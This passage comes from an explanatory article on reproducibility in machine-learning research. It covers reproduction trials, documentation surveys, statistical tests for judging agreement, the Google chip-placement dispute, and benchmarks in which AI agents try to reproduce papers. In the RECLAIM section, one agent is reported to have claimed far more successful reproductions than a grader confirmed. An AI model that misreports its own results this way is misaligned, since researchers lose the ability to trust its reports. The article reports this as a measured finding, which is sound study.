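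"Reproduced" means only that every experiment the team completed agreed with the paper, and the team rarely completed them all. For one of the six reproduced papers, the team completed just one of ten experiments. The team completed every experiment for only one of the six, and that paper had a single experiment. "Partly reproduced" requires only one experiment that agrees. A paper on an optimization method modelled on bee colonies received this label after one experiment agreed and seven did not, with another 60 never completed.

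The advantage of shared code is clearer if only full successes count, which were five of seven with code and one of 15 without. If code made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 0.4% of the time, compared with about 6% for the gap when partial successes also count.

Even so, the code may not explain the whole gap, because authors who release code may also describe their experiments better. The team also ran out of time on ten of the 15 papers without code, but on only two of the seven with it. Three of the five papers with no result ended that way, so those attempts were unfinished and are not evidence against the papers. The 33% therefore partly reflects how much a small team can rebuild in a working week.

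Gundersen and colleagues think they probably overestimated how much AI research is reproducible, because highly cited papers tend to be better than average. The results are also old. Gundersen's slides *MetaEval Keynote* (2020) contain almost the same tally, so the team had apparently done most of the work by then. The papers were published before the conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, and the team tried to reproduce them without today's AI coding tools. The study gives good reason to expect that reproduction succeeds more often with the authors' code than without it, but neither percentage is a reliable estimate for a paper published now.

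### Gaps in the data and gaps in the code

The team recorded 69 problems of 20 kinds. The most common kind, an ambiguous description of how the authors had implemented their method or experiment, affected 12 of the 22 papers. Of the 14 problems with data, 13 occurred in papers that the team failed to reproduce. Five papers specified a dataset that differed from the version available online, and four did not describe the split of their data into training, validation and test sets. The team could not reproduce any of these papers, even partly. Of the 18 problems with code, only three occurred in papers that failed, and in two of those the authors had shared a compiled program that nobody could inspect.

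Gundersen and colleagues conclude that poorly documented data predicts failure to reproduce a result, whereas poorly documented code does not, provided that the authors share it. The evidence about code is weak because a paper can hardly have badly documented code unless its authors released some, and six of the seven papers with released code were at least partly reproduced. Problems with code would therefore appear mostly in successful reproductions even if they did some harm. Testing whether they do harm would require comparing tidy code with untidy code, and one failure among seven papers is too few for that.

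The finding about data has more support. If a problem found in five of the 22 papers were harmless, all five would be among the 11 failures only 1.8% of the time. With 20 kinds of problem, one or two such patterns could still be luck, but this one also has an obvious explanation, since anyone who unknowingly trains on different data may get different numbers however good their code is. The team also fitted a statistical model that correctly sorted 91% of the papers into successes and failures, but this adds little because the model had 20 variables for 22 papers and the team did not test it on any others.

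Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026), in *From Guidelines to Practice*, came closer to comparing tidy and untidy code. They asked 47 volunteers each to run one method from computational social science, such as sorting texts by topic. Eighteen used public repositories with their original documentation, 19 used versions that the researchers had documented carefully, and ten used those versions in a ready-made environment. Success rates were 72%, 84% and 90%, differences small enough to be due to chance. Volunteers averaged 3.6 errors with the original documentation, 2.9 with the better documentation, and 0.8 when they also had the ready-made environment. Only the third group had significantly fewer errors caused by the repository.

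Authors who share code therefore probably help others more by packaging the environment than by improving the instructions. They should also include the expected output. Only 20% of the third group could compare their output with a reference, partly because several methods came without one. These volunteers only had to get a program running, which is much easier than checking a paper's conclusion.

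### Rebuilding without the authors' code

Between 2012 and 2017, Edward Raff tried to implement the methods of 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, without looking at the authors' code. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), he counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

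Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers and wrote to the authors about 50 of them. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the other 24. Gundersen and colleagues describe this as an increase from 63.5% to 84% after contacting authors, but the higher figure covers only the papers whose authors replied. He reproduced 46% of all 50, compared with 68% of the 205 he didn't write about, presumably because he wrote mainly when he was stuck.

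The replies can't have raised Raff's overall rate by more than about nine percentage points. Even if all 22 successes had depended on them, he would have reproduced 140 papers, or 55%, without them. The true effect may be smaller, since authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying. Asking is still an obvious step for a team stuck on one paper.

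Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and its authors and tested which were associated with success. He was more likely to reproduce papers that specified their hyperparameters. Gundersen and colleagues found no such association, but only six of the papers they studied omitted hyperparameters, so Raff's result deserves more weight. Raff worked without the authors' code, and his success rate did not differ significantly between papers with released code and papers without it. He never reproduced a paper that required a computing cluster, although he had access to one.

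Readability was the strongest predictor of successful reproduction, but this is nearly circular, because Raff measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he had an almost complete implementation. Papers with more tables and fewer equations per page were also reproduced more often, but with 26 features tested, those two associations are weak enough to be chance. Raff did not record why each attempt failed, but from memory he lists unclear notation, missing steps, missing settings and mathematical derivations left to the reader. He rarely suspected that a paper's results were false.

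His success rate and those of Gundersen and colleagues do not measure the same thing.

| | Gundersen and colleagues | Raff |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of papers | Most cited in AI | His own interests, often methods for a software library he was writing |
| Papers left out | Those with unavailable data or hardware | Those whose code he saw before succeeding |
| Authors' code | Used where available | Never used |
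| Time | Up to 40 hours per paper | No fixed limit; the longest effort was spread over 4.5 years |
| Help from authors | None | Replies about 26 papers |
| Minimum for success | One experiment that agrees, for a partial success | 75% of the claims |

The closest comparison is between Raff's 63.5% and the 33% for papers with only data, since neither involved the authors' code. Raff had more time, worked mostly on methods he knew and could ask for help. He also left out papers if he had looked at their released code, which probably raised his rate because people have the most reason to look when they are stuck, so the rule removed likely failures. But his standard for success was stricter than that for a partial success. Because of these differences, the gap between 63.5% and 86% doesn't measure the benefit of sharing code.

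### How much authors share

Trying to reproduce papers is slow, so other researchers have counted what papers document. For *State of the Art* (2018), Gundersen and Kjensmo checked 400 papers from AAAI and IJCAI, two large AI conferences, for the details a reader would need about the method, the data and the experiment. No paper gave all of them, and on average papers gave 20% to 30% of the details in each group. According to Gundersen's OECD essay, 6% of the papers explicitly stated a research question and 5% a hypothesis. Raff objected that Gundersen and Kjensmo had judged reproducibility by these details without testing whether including them made papers easier to reproduce.

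*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest count so far. It covers 56,800 papers from five leading conferences, AAAI, IJCAI, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, and used a language model to answer the same questions about each paper from its text. The percentages below are shares of the empirical papers.

| What the paper provides | 2014 | 2024 |
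|---|---|---|
| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| Open data | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of seven kinds of documentation | 8% | 43% |
| All seven | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The seven kinds are code, data, data splits, pseudocode, hardware, software versions and experimental settings. When the researchers checked 160 papers by hand, the model was right about code for 93% of them. But it could only detect whether a paper mentioned a link, not whether the link worked or the code was complete. The attempts to repeat experiments on commercial language models showed that code that looks complete often isn't.

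Coakley and colleagues also estimate that 64% of the empirical papers from 2024 are reproducible, up from 28% in 2014. They did not try to reproduce any. They multiplied the share of papers with code and data, and the 27% with only data, by the success rates from the trial with 22 papers:

$$0.64 \times 0.86 + 0.27 \times 0.33 \approx 0.64$$

The calculation in effect counts papers with private data as irreproducible. It also assumes that the success rates for famous papers from 2012 to 2016 apply to ordinary papers from 2024. The estimate falls to 35% if both success rates are at the bottom of their 95% intervals and rises to 78% if both are at the top. The growth in sharing is well established, but the 64% estimate is little more than a guess.

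Other counts are lower. Hicsonmez and colleagues found code-sharing rates of 40% to 50% at five leading conferences. Outside the main AI conferences, sharing can be much rarer. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Two thirds of the papers linked to their data or identified it precisely, but only 19% linked to their code. Of the 67 papers with links, 24 had at least one that no longer worked.

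Destefanis and colleagues also scored each paper on 27 yes-or-no questions about whether a reader could identify, obtain and reuse its materials. The median score was 52%, and scores ranged from 4% to 100%. Twenty-four of the papers did not test their models on unseen data, so even with good documentation, a second team that followed their methods exactly would repeat the mistake. Medical experiments are often hard to reproduce because their data are unavailable. Semmelrock and colleagues cite a review of 257 machine-learning papers on medical images, of which only 16 shared their data or used a public dataset.

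### What conferences and journals ask for

NeurIPS has had a reproducibility checklist since 2019. AAAI and IJCAI adopted theirs two years later, and ICML did the same in 2023. Since 2022, ICLR has invited authors to add an optional statement instead. Authors fill in the checklists themselves.

NeurIPS rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them, but it doesn't require authors to release code. The copy of its checklist in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) calls for "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", which may be a detailed description. The AAAI checklist is more specific. In the copy in *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026), authors report whether the submission includes all the code, whether they will publish it under a licence that allows research use, how they set seeds, and which hardware and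 software versions they used. They can answer "partial" or "no". AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, made the link to code and data optional for papers accepted in 2026.

The checklists have had little measurable effect. Coakley and colleagues compared how fast each kind of documentation spread at each conference before and after the conference adopted its checklist or guideline. It spread faster afterwards in 15 of 35 cases. Some checklists don't cover all seven kinds, but even in the 26 cases where the checklist covered the kind being measured, only 12 showed faster spread. Joelle Pineau and colleagues had earlier linked the checklists at NeurIPS and ICML to more code sharing, but sharing was already growing before the conferences adopted them.

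This comparison is a harsh test of the checklists because open data were already so common that their share could not keep rising at the same speed, and ICML had only two years of papers after its checklist. The clear exception is hardware, which authors described more often at every conference, especially NeurIPS. However, Gundersen and colleagues found no sign that describing the computing infrastructure helped a second team reproduce an experiment.

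Badges provide better evidence than checklists when they record a check by someone else. The relevant badge for an R4 reproduction is ACM's "Results Reproduced", if it was awarded after the definitions changed in 2020. A badge for the materials alone is weaker evidence for the result and may go out of date, as it did for half of the badged papers on commercial language models.

Teams that reproduce other people's experiments also need somewhere to publish. In 2026 NeurIPS had a track for reproducibility papers that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* had already accepted. The track strongly recommended that their authors share code as well.

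Gundersen and colleagues want conferences to expect code and data from all authors. Authors who withhold them would have to explain why, and a conference could reject the paper if their reasons were poor. That seems reasonable for code, which authors can usually release without compromising anyone's privacy. Exceptions would have to be common for medical records and other personal data.

### Replacing one part at a time

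Gundersen proposes keeping most of the original experiment and rewriting one part, as a compromise between repeating the authors' mistakes and rewriting everything. The second team should first run the original code unchanged to confirm that it gives the published result on the new machine. It can then rewrite the parts in turn, starting with the one that takes the least work, and compare each new part with the old one before running the whole experiment again.

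| Part to rewrite | What to compare | Mistakes this can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring program | Scores for the same saved predictions | A wrong formula, or test examples left out |
| Data preparation | The prepared examples, and which set each belongs to | Duplicates in the training and test sets |
| New method | Average scores over several seeds | Code that differs from the paper's description |
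| Older method in the comparison | Average scores over several seeds, after equal tuning | A baseline with poor settings |

The first two comparisons can be nearly exact. Two scoring programs that read the same 10,000 predicted digits should report the same error rate, so any difference means one has a bug or they use different definitions. Two implementations of a network will rarely train to identical weights, so the team has to allow for run-to-run variation when comparing the methods.

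The programmer who rewrites a part should work from the paper and not read the corresponding code until her version runs. If the two versions disagree, she can then read the original to find out why. This keeps most of the independence of Raff's approach but gives her a way to explain a failed attempt.

Rewriting one part of a program can't expose a mistake in how the parts fit together. Suppose the original program fills in missing values before it separates the training data from the test data, as in one of the civil-war studies. If the team rewrites only the step that fills in the values, the new code will still receive the whole dataset and leak information from the test set, so the two versions will agree perfectly. To find the leak, the team has to rewrite both steps together or trace the data from one to the other.

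## Deciding whether the result was reproduced

A second team that tries to reproduce a paper's results almost never gets exactly the same numbers. It has to decide whether the difference matters, which depends on whether the paper's claim is about a score, a ranking or something broader.

### Three degrees of agreement

Gundersen grades a successful reproduction by how much of the original result it matches. An experiment is outcome reproducible if the second team's program gives the same output as the original. It is analysis reproducible if the output differs but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion. It is interpretation reproducible if the output and analysis both differ but the conclusion is the same. Each label combines the grade's initial with the type of reproduction, so OR4 means the same outcome from text, code and data, and IR1 means the same conclusion from text alone.

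In *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, Gundersen and colleagues apply this to a 1998 comparison in which Yann LeCun and colleagues found that a convolutional network classified MNIST digits better than a dense network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. LeCun's team published the paper and the images but no code. A second team has to write both networks itself, so its reproduction is type R3.

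| What the second team finds | Label |
|---|---|
| Both networks give every test image the same label as in 1998 | OR3 |
| Some labels differ, but the convolutional network again has a significantly lower error rate | AR3 |
| The team uses another measure, such as the F1 score, and the convolutional network is again significantly better | IR3 |
| The convolutional network is not significantly better | None |

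Nobody can award OR3 here, even if the error rates are equal, because LeCun's team did not publish the labels its networks predicted. Gundersen and colleagues report that only 4% of AI studies publish their outcomes. OR1 and OR2 are hardly possible, because a team that collects new digits has no test images in common with the original.

The degrees measure how closely a result matches the original, but a closer match is not always stronger evidence. A conclusion graded IR1 has held under more changes than one graded OR4. However, a team free to choose its analysis can try several until one supports the original conclusion. The team should therefore choose any alternative analysis before seeing the results, and run the original analysis first.

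Researchers in language processing use a similar division. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites Cohen and colleagues, who distinguish reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. It also cites Anya Belz and colleagues, who reviewed 34 studies that repeated earlier work under the same conditions. Only 14% of the values exactly matched the originals, and a quarter of the deviations were larger than 5%.

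### How close is close enough

The following numbers are invented. Both teams train each network five times, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.10 percentage points throughout.

| | Dense network's error | Convolutional network's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.50% | 0.90% | 0.60 |
| Reproduction | 1.55% | 1.05% | 0.50 |

The simplest rule is a tolerance $\delta$, the largest difference between the two gains that the second team will accept. The team might choose 0.30 points because a method with half the published gain would still be worth using. The two gains differ by 0.10, so the reproduction passes. The team has to write the tolerance down before it runs anything, because afterwards it can always find one that gives the verdict it wants. A tolerance also doesn't account for chance, so a single lucky run could pass.

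A confidence interval for the difference between the methods shows whether the second team's own runs support the ranking. With $n$ runs of each method, a gain of $d_2$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% interval is

$$d_2 \pm t\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 0.50 \pm 2.31 \times 0.10 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{5}} = 0.50 \pm 0.15$$

The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's distribution and accounts for the uncertainty in estimating $s$ from few runs. The interval, 0.35 to 0.65, excludes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the convolutional network's lead.

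A prediction interval shows where the second gain should fall if both teams are measuring the same thing. It starts from the original gain $d_1$ and allows for chance in both experiments:

$$d_1 \pm t\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_1}+\frac{2}{n_2}} = 0.60 \pm 0.21$$

The second gain, 0.50, lies between 0.39 and 0.81, so it is compatible with the original. Checking whether the new result falls inside the original's confidence interval is a common mistake, because that interval doesn't account for chance variation in the new result. The convolutional network's new error, 1.05%, is outside the original's confidence interval (0.78% to 1.02%) but inside the prediction interval (0.72% to 1.08%). Even with many runs, a perfect repeat with the same number of runs as the original would fall outside the original's 95% confidence interval about 17% of the time.

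A new result that falls inside a prediction interval is weak evidence of reproduction if the interval is wide. An equivalence test instead assumes that the gains differ by at least $\delta$ until the data show otherwise. The team computes a 90% interval for the difference between the gains and checks whether all of it lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

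$$(d_2-d_1) \pm t\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_1}+\frac{2}{n_2}} = -0.10 \pm 0.16$$

The interval extends from −0.26 to 0.06, within the tolerance of 0.30, so the gains are equivalent by this standard. If both teams had got the same averages from three runs each, the interval would have extended from −0.31 to 0.11 and the test would have failed. This would have meant only that there were too few runs to decide whether the gains were equivalent.

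Belz and colleagues grade reproductions in language processing with a coefficient of variation, which expresses the spread of the results as a percentage of their mean. The version for small samples is

$$CV^* = 100\left(1+\frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{s^*}{|\bar{x}|}$$

where $n$ is now the number of results compared, $\bar{x}$ is their mean and $s^*$ is their standard deviation, corrected for the small sample. For two results it comes to almost exactly the difference divided by the mean. The error rates of 0.90% and 1.05% give 15%.

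The measure lets researchers compare reproductions of very different scores, but it depends on how they express the score. Stating the same two results as accuracies (99.10% and 98.95%) lowers the coefficient from 15% to 0.15%. There is also no general threshold. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) gives typical values from the life sciences: under 10% for enzyme assays, 20–50% for tests on cells or live animals, and over 300% for measuring the concentration of a virus. According to the paper, automatic scores in language processing will probably vary much less than human ratings, but researchers still have to establish the usual ranges.

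A result can be a single score, a set of scores, or a set of labels. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), which repeats a human evaluation of a program that detects translation errors, follows guidelines that call for a different measure for each: the coefficient of variation for a single score, Pearson's correlation for a set of scores, and Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement that allows for chance) for labels. A correlation can be misleading on its own, because it would still be perfect if every score in the reproduction were ten points lower than in the original.

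### When the score and the ranking disagree

Suppose a third team trains both digit classifiers for fewer passes and gets error rates of 2.40% and 1.70%. The convolutional network's 1.70% is almost twice the published figure and far outside the prediction interval. It is still 0.70 percentage points lower than the other classifier's error, so the team has reproduced the ranking but not the score.

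The opposite can happen when two methods are nearly equal. If a paper reports 0.90% for one convolutional network and 0.95% for another, and a second team gets 0.94% and 0.91%, each score has moved by only 0.04 points but the order has reversed. With five runs each, the standard error of the difference is 0.06 points. Neither team has shown that either network is better, so the original claim was already unsupported before the second team began.

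A team checking a claim that one method outperforms another should apply its tests to the difference between their scores. If the claim is about a level of performance, such as a network misreading fewer than 1% of digits, the team should test the score itself.

### Papers with many experiments

When a paper reports dozens of comparisons, some will agree with the reproduction and others won't. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held up. Gundersen and colleagues, in their trial with 22 papers, required every completed experiment to agree for a full success and called any mixture a partial success. Applying the 75% threshold to experiments only approximates Raff's rule, since one claim may rest on several experiments, but it shows how much the choice of rule matters. The table applies this threshold to three papers from the trial, by Li, Niu and Xiao; Saad, Bovik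 and Charrier; and Rodriguez and Laio.

| Paper | Experiments | Completed | Agreed | Gundersen's verdict | 75% of completed | 75% of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 46 | 46 | 34 | Partial success | Fails, at 74% | Fails, at 74% |
| Saad and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 1 | Success | Passes | Fails, at 10% |
| Rodriguez and Laio | 7 | 6 | 6 | Success | Passes | Passes, at 86% |

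If one more of Li's experiments had agreed, the paper would have passed the 75% rule with 35 of 46, but Gundersen's verdict would still have been a partial success. Across all 22 papers, 11 (50%) were at least partly reproduced. Requiring agreement in 75% of the completed experiments reduces this to six papers (27%), and counting unfinished experiments as failures leaves two (9%). The last rule is unfair to authors whose experiments take a long time, but the first gives a paper credit for results that nobody checked.

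Requiring every experiment to agree is too strict for papers with many experiments. If a paper had 46 true findings, each with an independent 90% chance of reproducing, all 46 would reproduce less than 1% of the time, while at least 75% of them would reproduce over 99% of the time. Counting a paper as partially reproduced when at least one experiment agrees is too lenient. If all 46 findings were false but each had an independent 5% chance of agreeing by luck, at least one would agree 91% of the time.

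None of these rules weights claims by importance. A paper can pass because 75% of its claims were reproduced, even if the claim in its title was not. It is better to name the main claim beforehand, judge it separately, and report how many of the other claims were reproduced and how many experiments were left unfinished.

### What a failure means

A failed reproduction may mean that the claim is false, that the documentation is incomplete or that the second team made a mistake. It may also be due to chance if either team did few runs. Researchers can often find the cause with further checks, but not from the verdict alone.

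| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The claim is false | The authors' own code also loses the gain with new seeds, a corrected error or a better-tuned baseline |
| The documentation is incomplete | The result depends on a choice that the paper doesn't mention |
| The reproduction is faulty | The team's program also fails on a case where others have matched the published score |
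| Chance | The gain returns when the team adds runs |

Desai and colleagues suggest that when checks conflict, the more demanding one should generally take precedence. They rank a test of the same hypothesis with a new design highest and a repeat by the original team lowest. This rule works well when the more demanding check succeeds. But if rewritten code fails to reproduce a result that a careful run of the original code did reproduce, the failure shouldn't take precedence until somebody has checked the rewritten code for mistakes.

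### The dispute over Google's chip-placement method

All of these difficulties appear in a dispute about computer chips that began in 2021. Before they place a chip's millions of small logic cells, engineers have to place its macros, which are large blocks such as memories. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, described a method from Google that learns to do this by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a reward. It puts the macros on a grid one at a time, and another program then places clusters of cells around them. The reward is higher when the proxy cost, a quick estimate of the layout's quality, is lower:

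$$\text{proxy cost} = \text{wirelength} + 0.5 \times \text{density} + 0.5 \times \text{congestion}$$

The paper, published in *Nature*, reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts on all key measures. It also reported better results than RePlAce, an academic placement program, and simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that makes random changes and accepts bad ones less often as the search goes on.

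Outsiders could not repeat this from what Google shared. Google released code in January 2022, but the programs that compute the proxy cost and place the cell clusters were available only in compiled form. Most of the test data were parts of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and remained private. The main public example was a processor called Ariane. Patrick Madden, a specialist in chip design, told Communications of the ACM that he was troubled by Google's reluctance to use the field's public benchmarks.

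Two groups tried to fill the gaps. One, inside Google, included the chip-design researcher Igor Markov and concluded in 2022 that well-implemented annealing beat the new method. The other was at the University of California, San Diego, where Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, wrote their own annealing program, a set of public tests and open versions of the two hidden programs. They presented a first study in 2023, and a journal accepted a much extended one in December 2025.

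In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined the two evaluations and argued that Google's method performed worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software. He also wrote that the *Nature* paper withheld some critical steps of the method and most of the inputs. He repeated this criticism in the version published in 2024, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*.

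Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego team had not run the method they described. The extended study answers most of their objections.

| Objection to the first San Diego study | Change in the extended study | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training, although the method normally practises on other chip blocks first | Used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, and also pre-trained its own | Pre-training failed on the largest design and on more varied data |
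| 26 processes collecting experience instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16 | 256 processes, still 8 GPUs | Fewer resources than Google's, with longer training to compensate |
| Training stopped too early | Up to twice the recommended training, and repeats of runs that failed | Some runs still failed |
| Old chip technology, at 45 and 12 nanometres | Added tests at 7 nanometres | No access to TPU designs |
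| Test data unavailable despite more than ten requests | Published code, data and scripts | The 12-nanometre technology is proprietary |

Goldie and colleagues also point out that Markov had not disclosed his part in one of the two evaluations, and that he worked for a company selling competing software. A Google committee had found that evaluation's claims unsupported. *Nature* investigated the paper and published an addendum in 2024, having found little to correct by Goldie and colleagues' account. They also say that another Google team replicated the results before the code was released, and that Google has used the layouts in three generations of TPU. The replication is useful evidence, but a team at the same company doesn't meet Snelleman and colleagues' condition of having no conflict of interest. Google's use of the layouts shows that they are good enough to manufacture, but it doesn't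 show that annealing would have done worse.

The extended study's most informative test uses Google's own 7-nanometre version of Ariane. Lower costs are better.

| Placement of Ariane | Proxy cost |
|---|---|
| Google's method, best run published by Google | 0.787 |
| Google's method, trained from scratch in San Diego | 0.772 |
| Google's pre-trained model, trained further in San Diego | 0.761 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 |
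| Human expert | 1.126 |
| RePlAce | 1.219 |

The San Diego team slightly improved on Google's score. The method again beat the human expert and RePlAce on this measure but lost to annealing, and a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain that loss. Annealing took 11 hours on 80 processor threads, while the two versions of Google's method took 38 and 55 hours on a much larger system with eight GPUs. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) likewise criticizes the method for learning inefficiently from its trials.

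However, the annealing program was stronger than the one in the *Nature* paper. Its success shows that the original baseline was too weak to establish that reinforcement learning is the better approach, but not that Google misreported the original comparison.

A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between single runs could be due to chance, so Cheng and colleagues also measured variation, on a version of Ariane in an academic 7-nanometre technology. Nine runs of Google's method from scratch averaged 0.949 and ten annealing runs averaged 0.925, both with a standard deviation of about 0.010. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.014 to 0.034 if the nine runs are treated as independent, but they used only three seeds. Averaging the runs for each seed before comparing the methods widens the interval to about 0.003 to 0.045, which still favours annealing.

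The choice of seed affected the results. All three runs with seed 333 were worse than all six with the other seeds. The San Diego team used seed 333 by default in the rest of its study, so its main table may make the method look somewhat worse than it is. The team did not repeat this test with the pre-trained model, the version that Google's authors defend.

Whether the result was reproduced also depends on the measure. Over nine other test cases, annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six, and Google's method had the lowest in the three that used the largest design. Engineers care more about the finished chip, and the pre-trained model met the chip's timing targets better than annealing in more than half of the cases. The model had a lower proxy cost than RePlAce in all nine, but a newer version of RePlAce than the one in the *Nature* paper produced shorter wiring in six. On the two larger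 designs, human experts did better than the model on the final measures in five of six cases.

These reversals are possible because the proxy cost predicts the final measures poorly. In 30 layouts of one chip, the rank correlation between the proxy cost and the final measures was between 0.05 and 0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Goldie and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this finding that such proxies often correlate only weakly with the real goal, and that this one needed adjusting for older technology. The extended study found the weak correlation at 7 nanometres too.

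As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* paper's claims by outsiders. The documentation was certainly incomplete, and the public tests now count against the claim that the method beats annealing. No one outside Google has tested the method on TPU designs. Google could settle much of the dispute without releasing those designs by running San Diego's published annealing program on them and having an outside referee compare the finished layouts.

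## Having AI agents carry out the reproduction

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer, read the output and decide what to do next. Given a paper, it can install the software, write missing code, train the model and compare the results with the published ones. The trial with 22 papers allowed up to 40 hours of researcher time per paper. Agents may need only a few hours, and in one recent test an attempt cost about $12.

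### Setting an agent to work

That test is RECLAIM, a benchmark from September 2026 that Salunkhe and colleagues built from 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The procedure has five steps.

1. Before any agent starts, the researchers choose the cheapest experiment in the paper that still supports its central claim, and write down the published value and a tolerance. For a paper on adapting an image-recognition model, the target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images.
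2. The agent gets the paper, its supplement, links to whatever the authors released, and the target. It has to work out the experiment's settings itself.
3. It also gets a fixed number of hours on H100 GPUs, based on an estimate of what the experiment needs.
4. It installs software, fixes errors, books GPU time and finally writes a report saying whether it reproduced the result.
5. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, traces each reported number through the logs and saved outputs. It can recompute a score from those outputs but does not repeat the experiment. It gives a grade from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a reproduction.

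The agents' own reports would have been an unreliable measure of success. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but the grader confirmed only 10 of its attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19, fewer than the 27 the grader confirmed.

### Rerunning released code

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can run code that already works. In its hardest version, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file, but no script to install or run everything, and must answer questions about the output. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), no agent scored above 21% in 2024. A model released in late 2025 reached 78%, and the maintainers then declared the benchmark solved.

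In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked through the agents' logs and found errors in 15 tasks, such as wrong reference answers. Another 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that came with the code. After they corrected the benchmark, the best agent solved all 39 tasks and several others missed only one.

The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks with one program and 51% with another, so a score describes the model and software together. The agents were also poor judges of their own work. In repeated runs, five agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence did not predict which runs succeeded.

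In a small randomized trial on 20 papers, working with an agent more than halved the time people needed to rerun an experiment. The real saving was probably larger, because a fifth of the people working alone hit the three-hour limit before finishing.

CORE-Bench includes only code that somebody had already managed to run, so agents' near-perfect scores on it show that they can run working code, but not how much released code works. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much does. The researchers selected 1,463 results from 36 ICML 2026 papers with public code and had five people, helped by coding agents, repeat each experiment separately.

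| Outcome of the human attempts | Share of results |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the published number | 70.3% |
| Ran, but disagreed with it | 12.5% |
| Could not run because of missing files, software conflicts or faulty code | 12.7% |
| Needed too much computing or restricted access | 4.4% |

Only the 1,029 results in the first row became tasks for agents. An agent's number has to fall within a prediction interval around the average $\bar{x}$ of the five human results, whose standard deviation is $s$:

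$$\bar{x} \pm \max\left(2.78\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}},\;\; 0.01\,|\bar{x}|\right)$$

The agent's number fails if it falls outside the interval, even if it is better than the published one. A separate model also checks that the agent actually measured the number.

With the original code, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 89.2% of these tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the weakest of the four models, on 67.6%. The tasks exclude the 30% of selected results that the people had failed to match, so the figure for Opus 5 corresponds to about 63% of all selected results.

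Wang and colleagues then had Opus 5 turn each paper's code into a package with repaired code, a fixed environment, scripts for launching each experiment, and a guide recording every decision. Fresh agents working from these packages succeeded on 90.8% to 94.7% of the tasks. One paper's released code gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. Gemini got a loss of 8.898 with that code and 2.288 with the repaired version, close to the 2.303 reported in the paper. The paper's authors had presumably sorted the images in a step missing from their release.

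### Rebuilding from the paper

Rebuilding an experiment without the authors' code is harder. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to do this for 20 prominent papers from ICML 2024. They worked with the papers' authors to divide the job into 8,316 separately graded items (OpenAI, 2025), so scores measure the share of credit earned rather than the share of papers reproduced. On a subset of the papers, the best agent at launch scored 27%, while human researchers scored 41%.

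The latest PaperBench score on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, is 63.5%, by Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This is not directly comparable with the human score of 41%, which covers only a subset of the papers. OpenAI also used a ten-paper version to test its GPT-5.2-Codex model, so two scores called "PaperBench" may cover different papers.

Training an agent specifically for this work helps. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) did this with a fairly small model of 27 billion parameters, which then did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers kept out of its training.

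The strongest agents still rarely complete a reproduction in other sciences. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) set 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. The grader deletes everything the agent's program has produced, runs the program again from scratch without internet access, and scores only the new output. GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 59% of the credit, but it passed the 90% needed for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks (14%). On 71 of the 93 tasks, no agent achieved a full reproduction. Most agents could build and run a simulation but did worse at producing evidence that it supported the paper's claim. These tasks require specialized simulators, so the 14% is not an estimate of the success rate in machine learning.

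### The 400 attempts in RECLAIM

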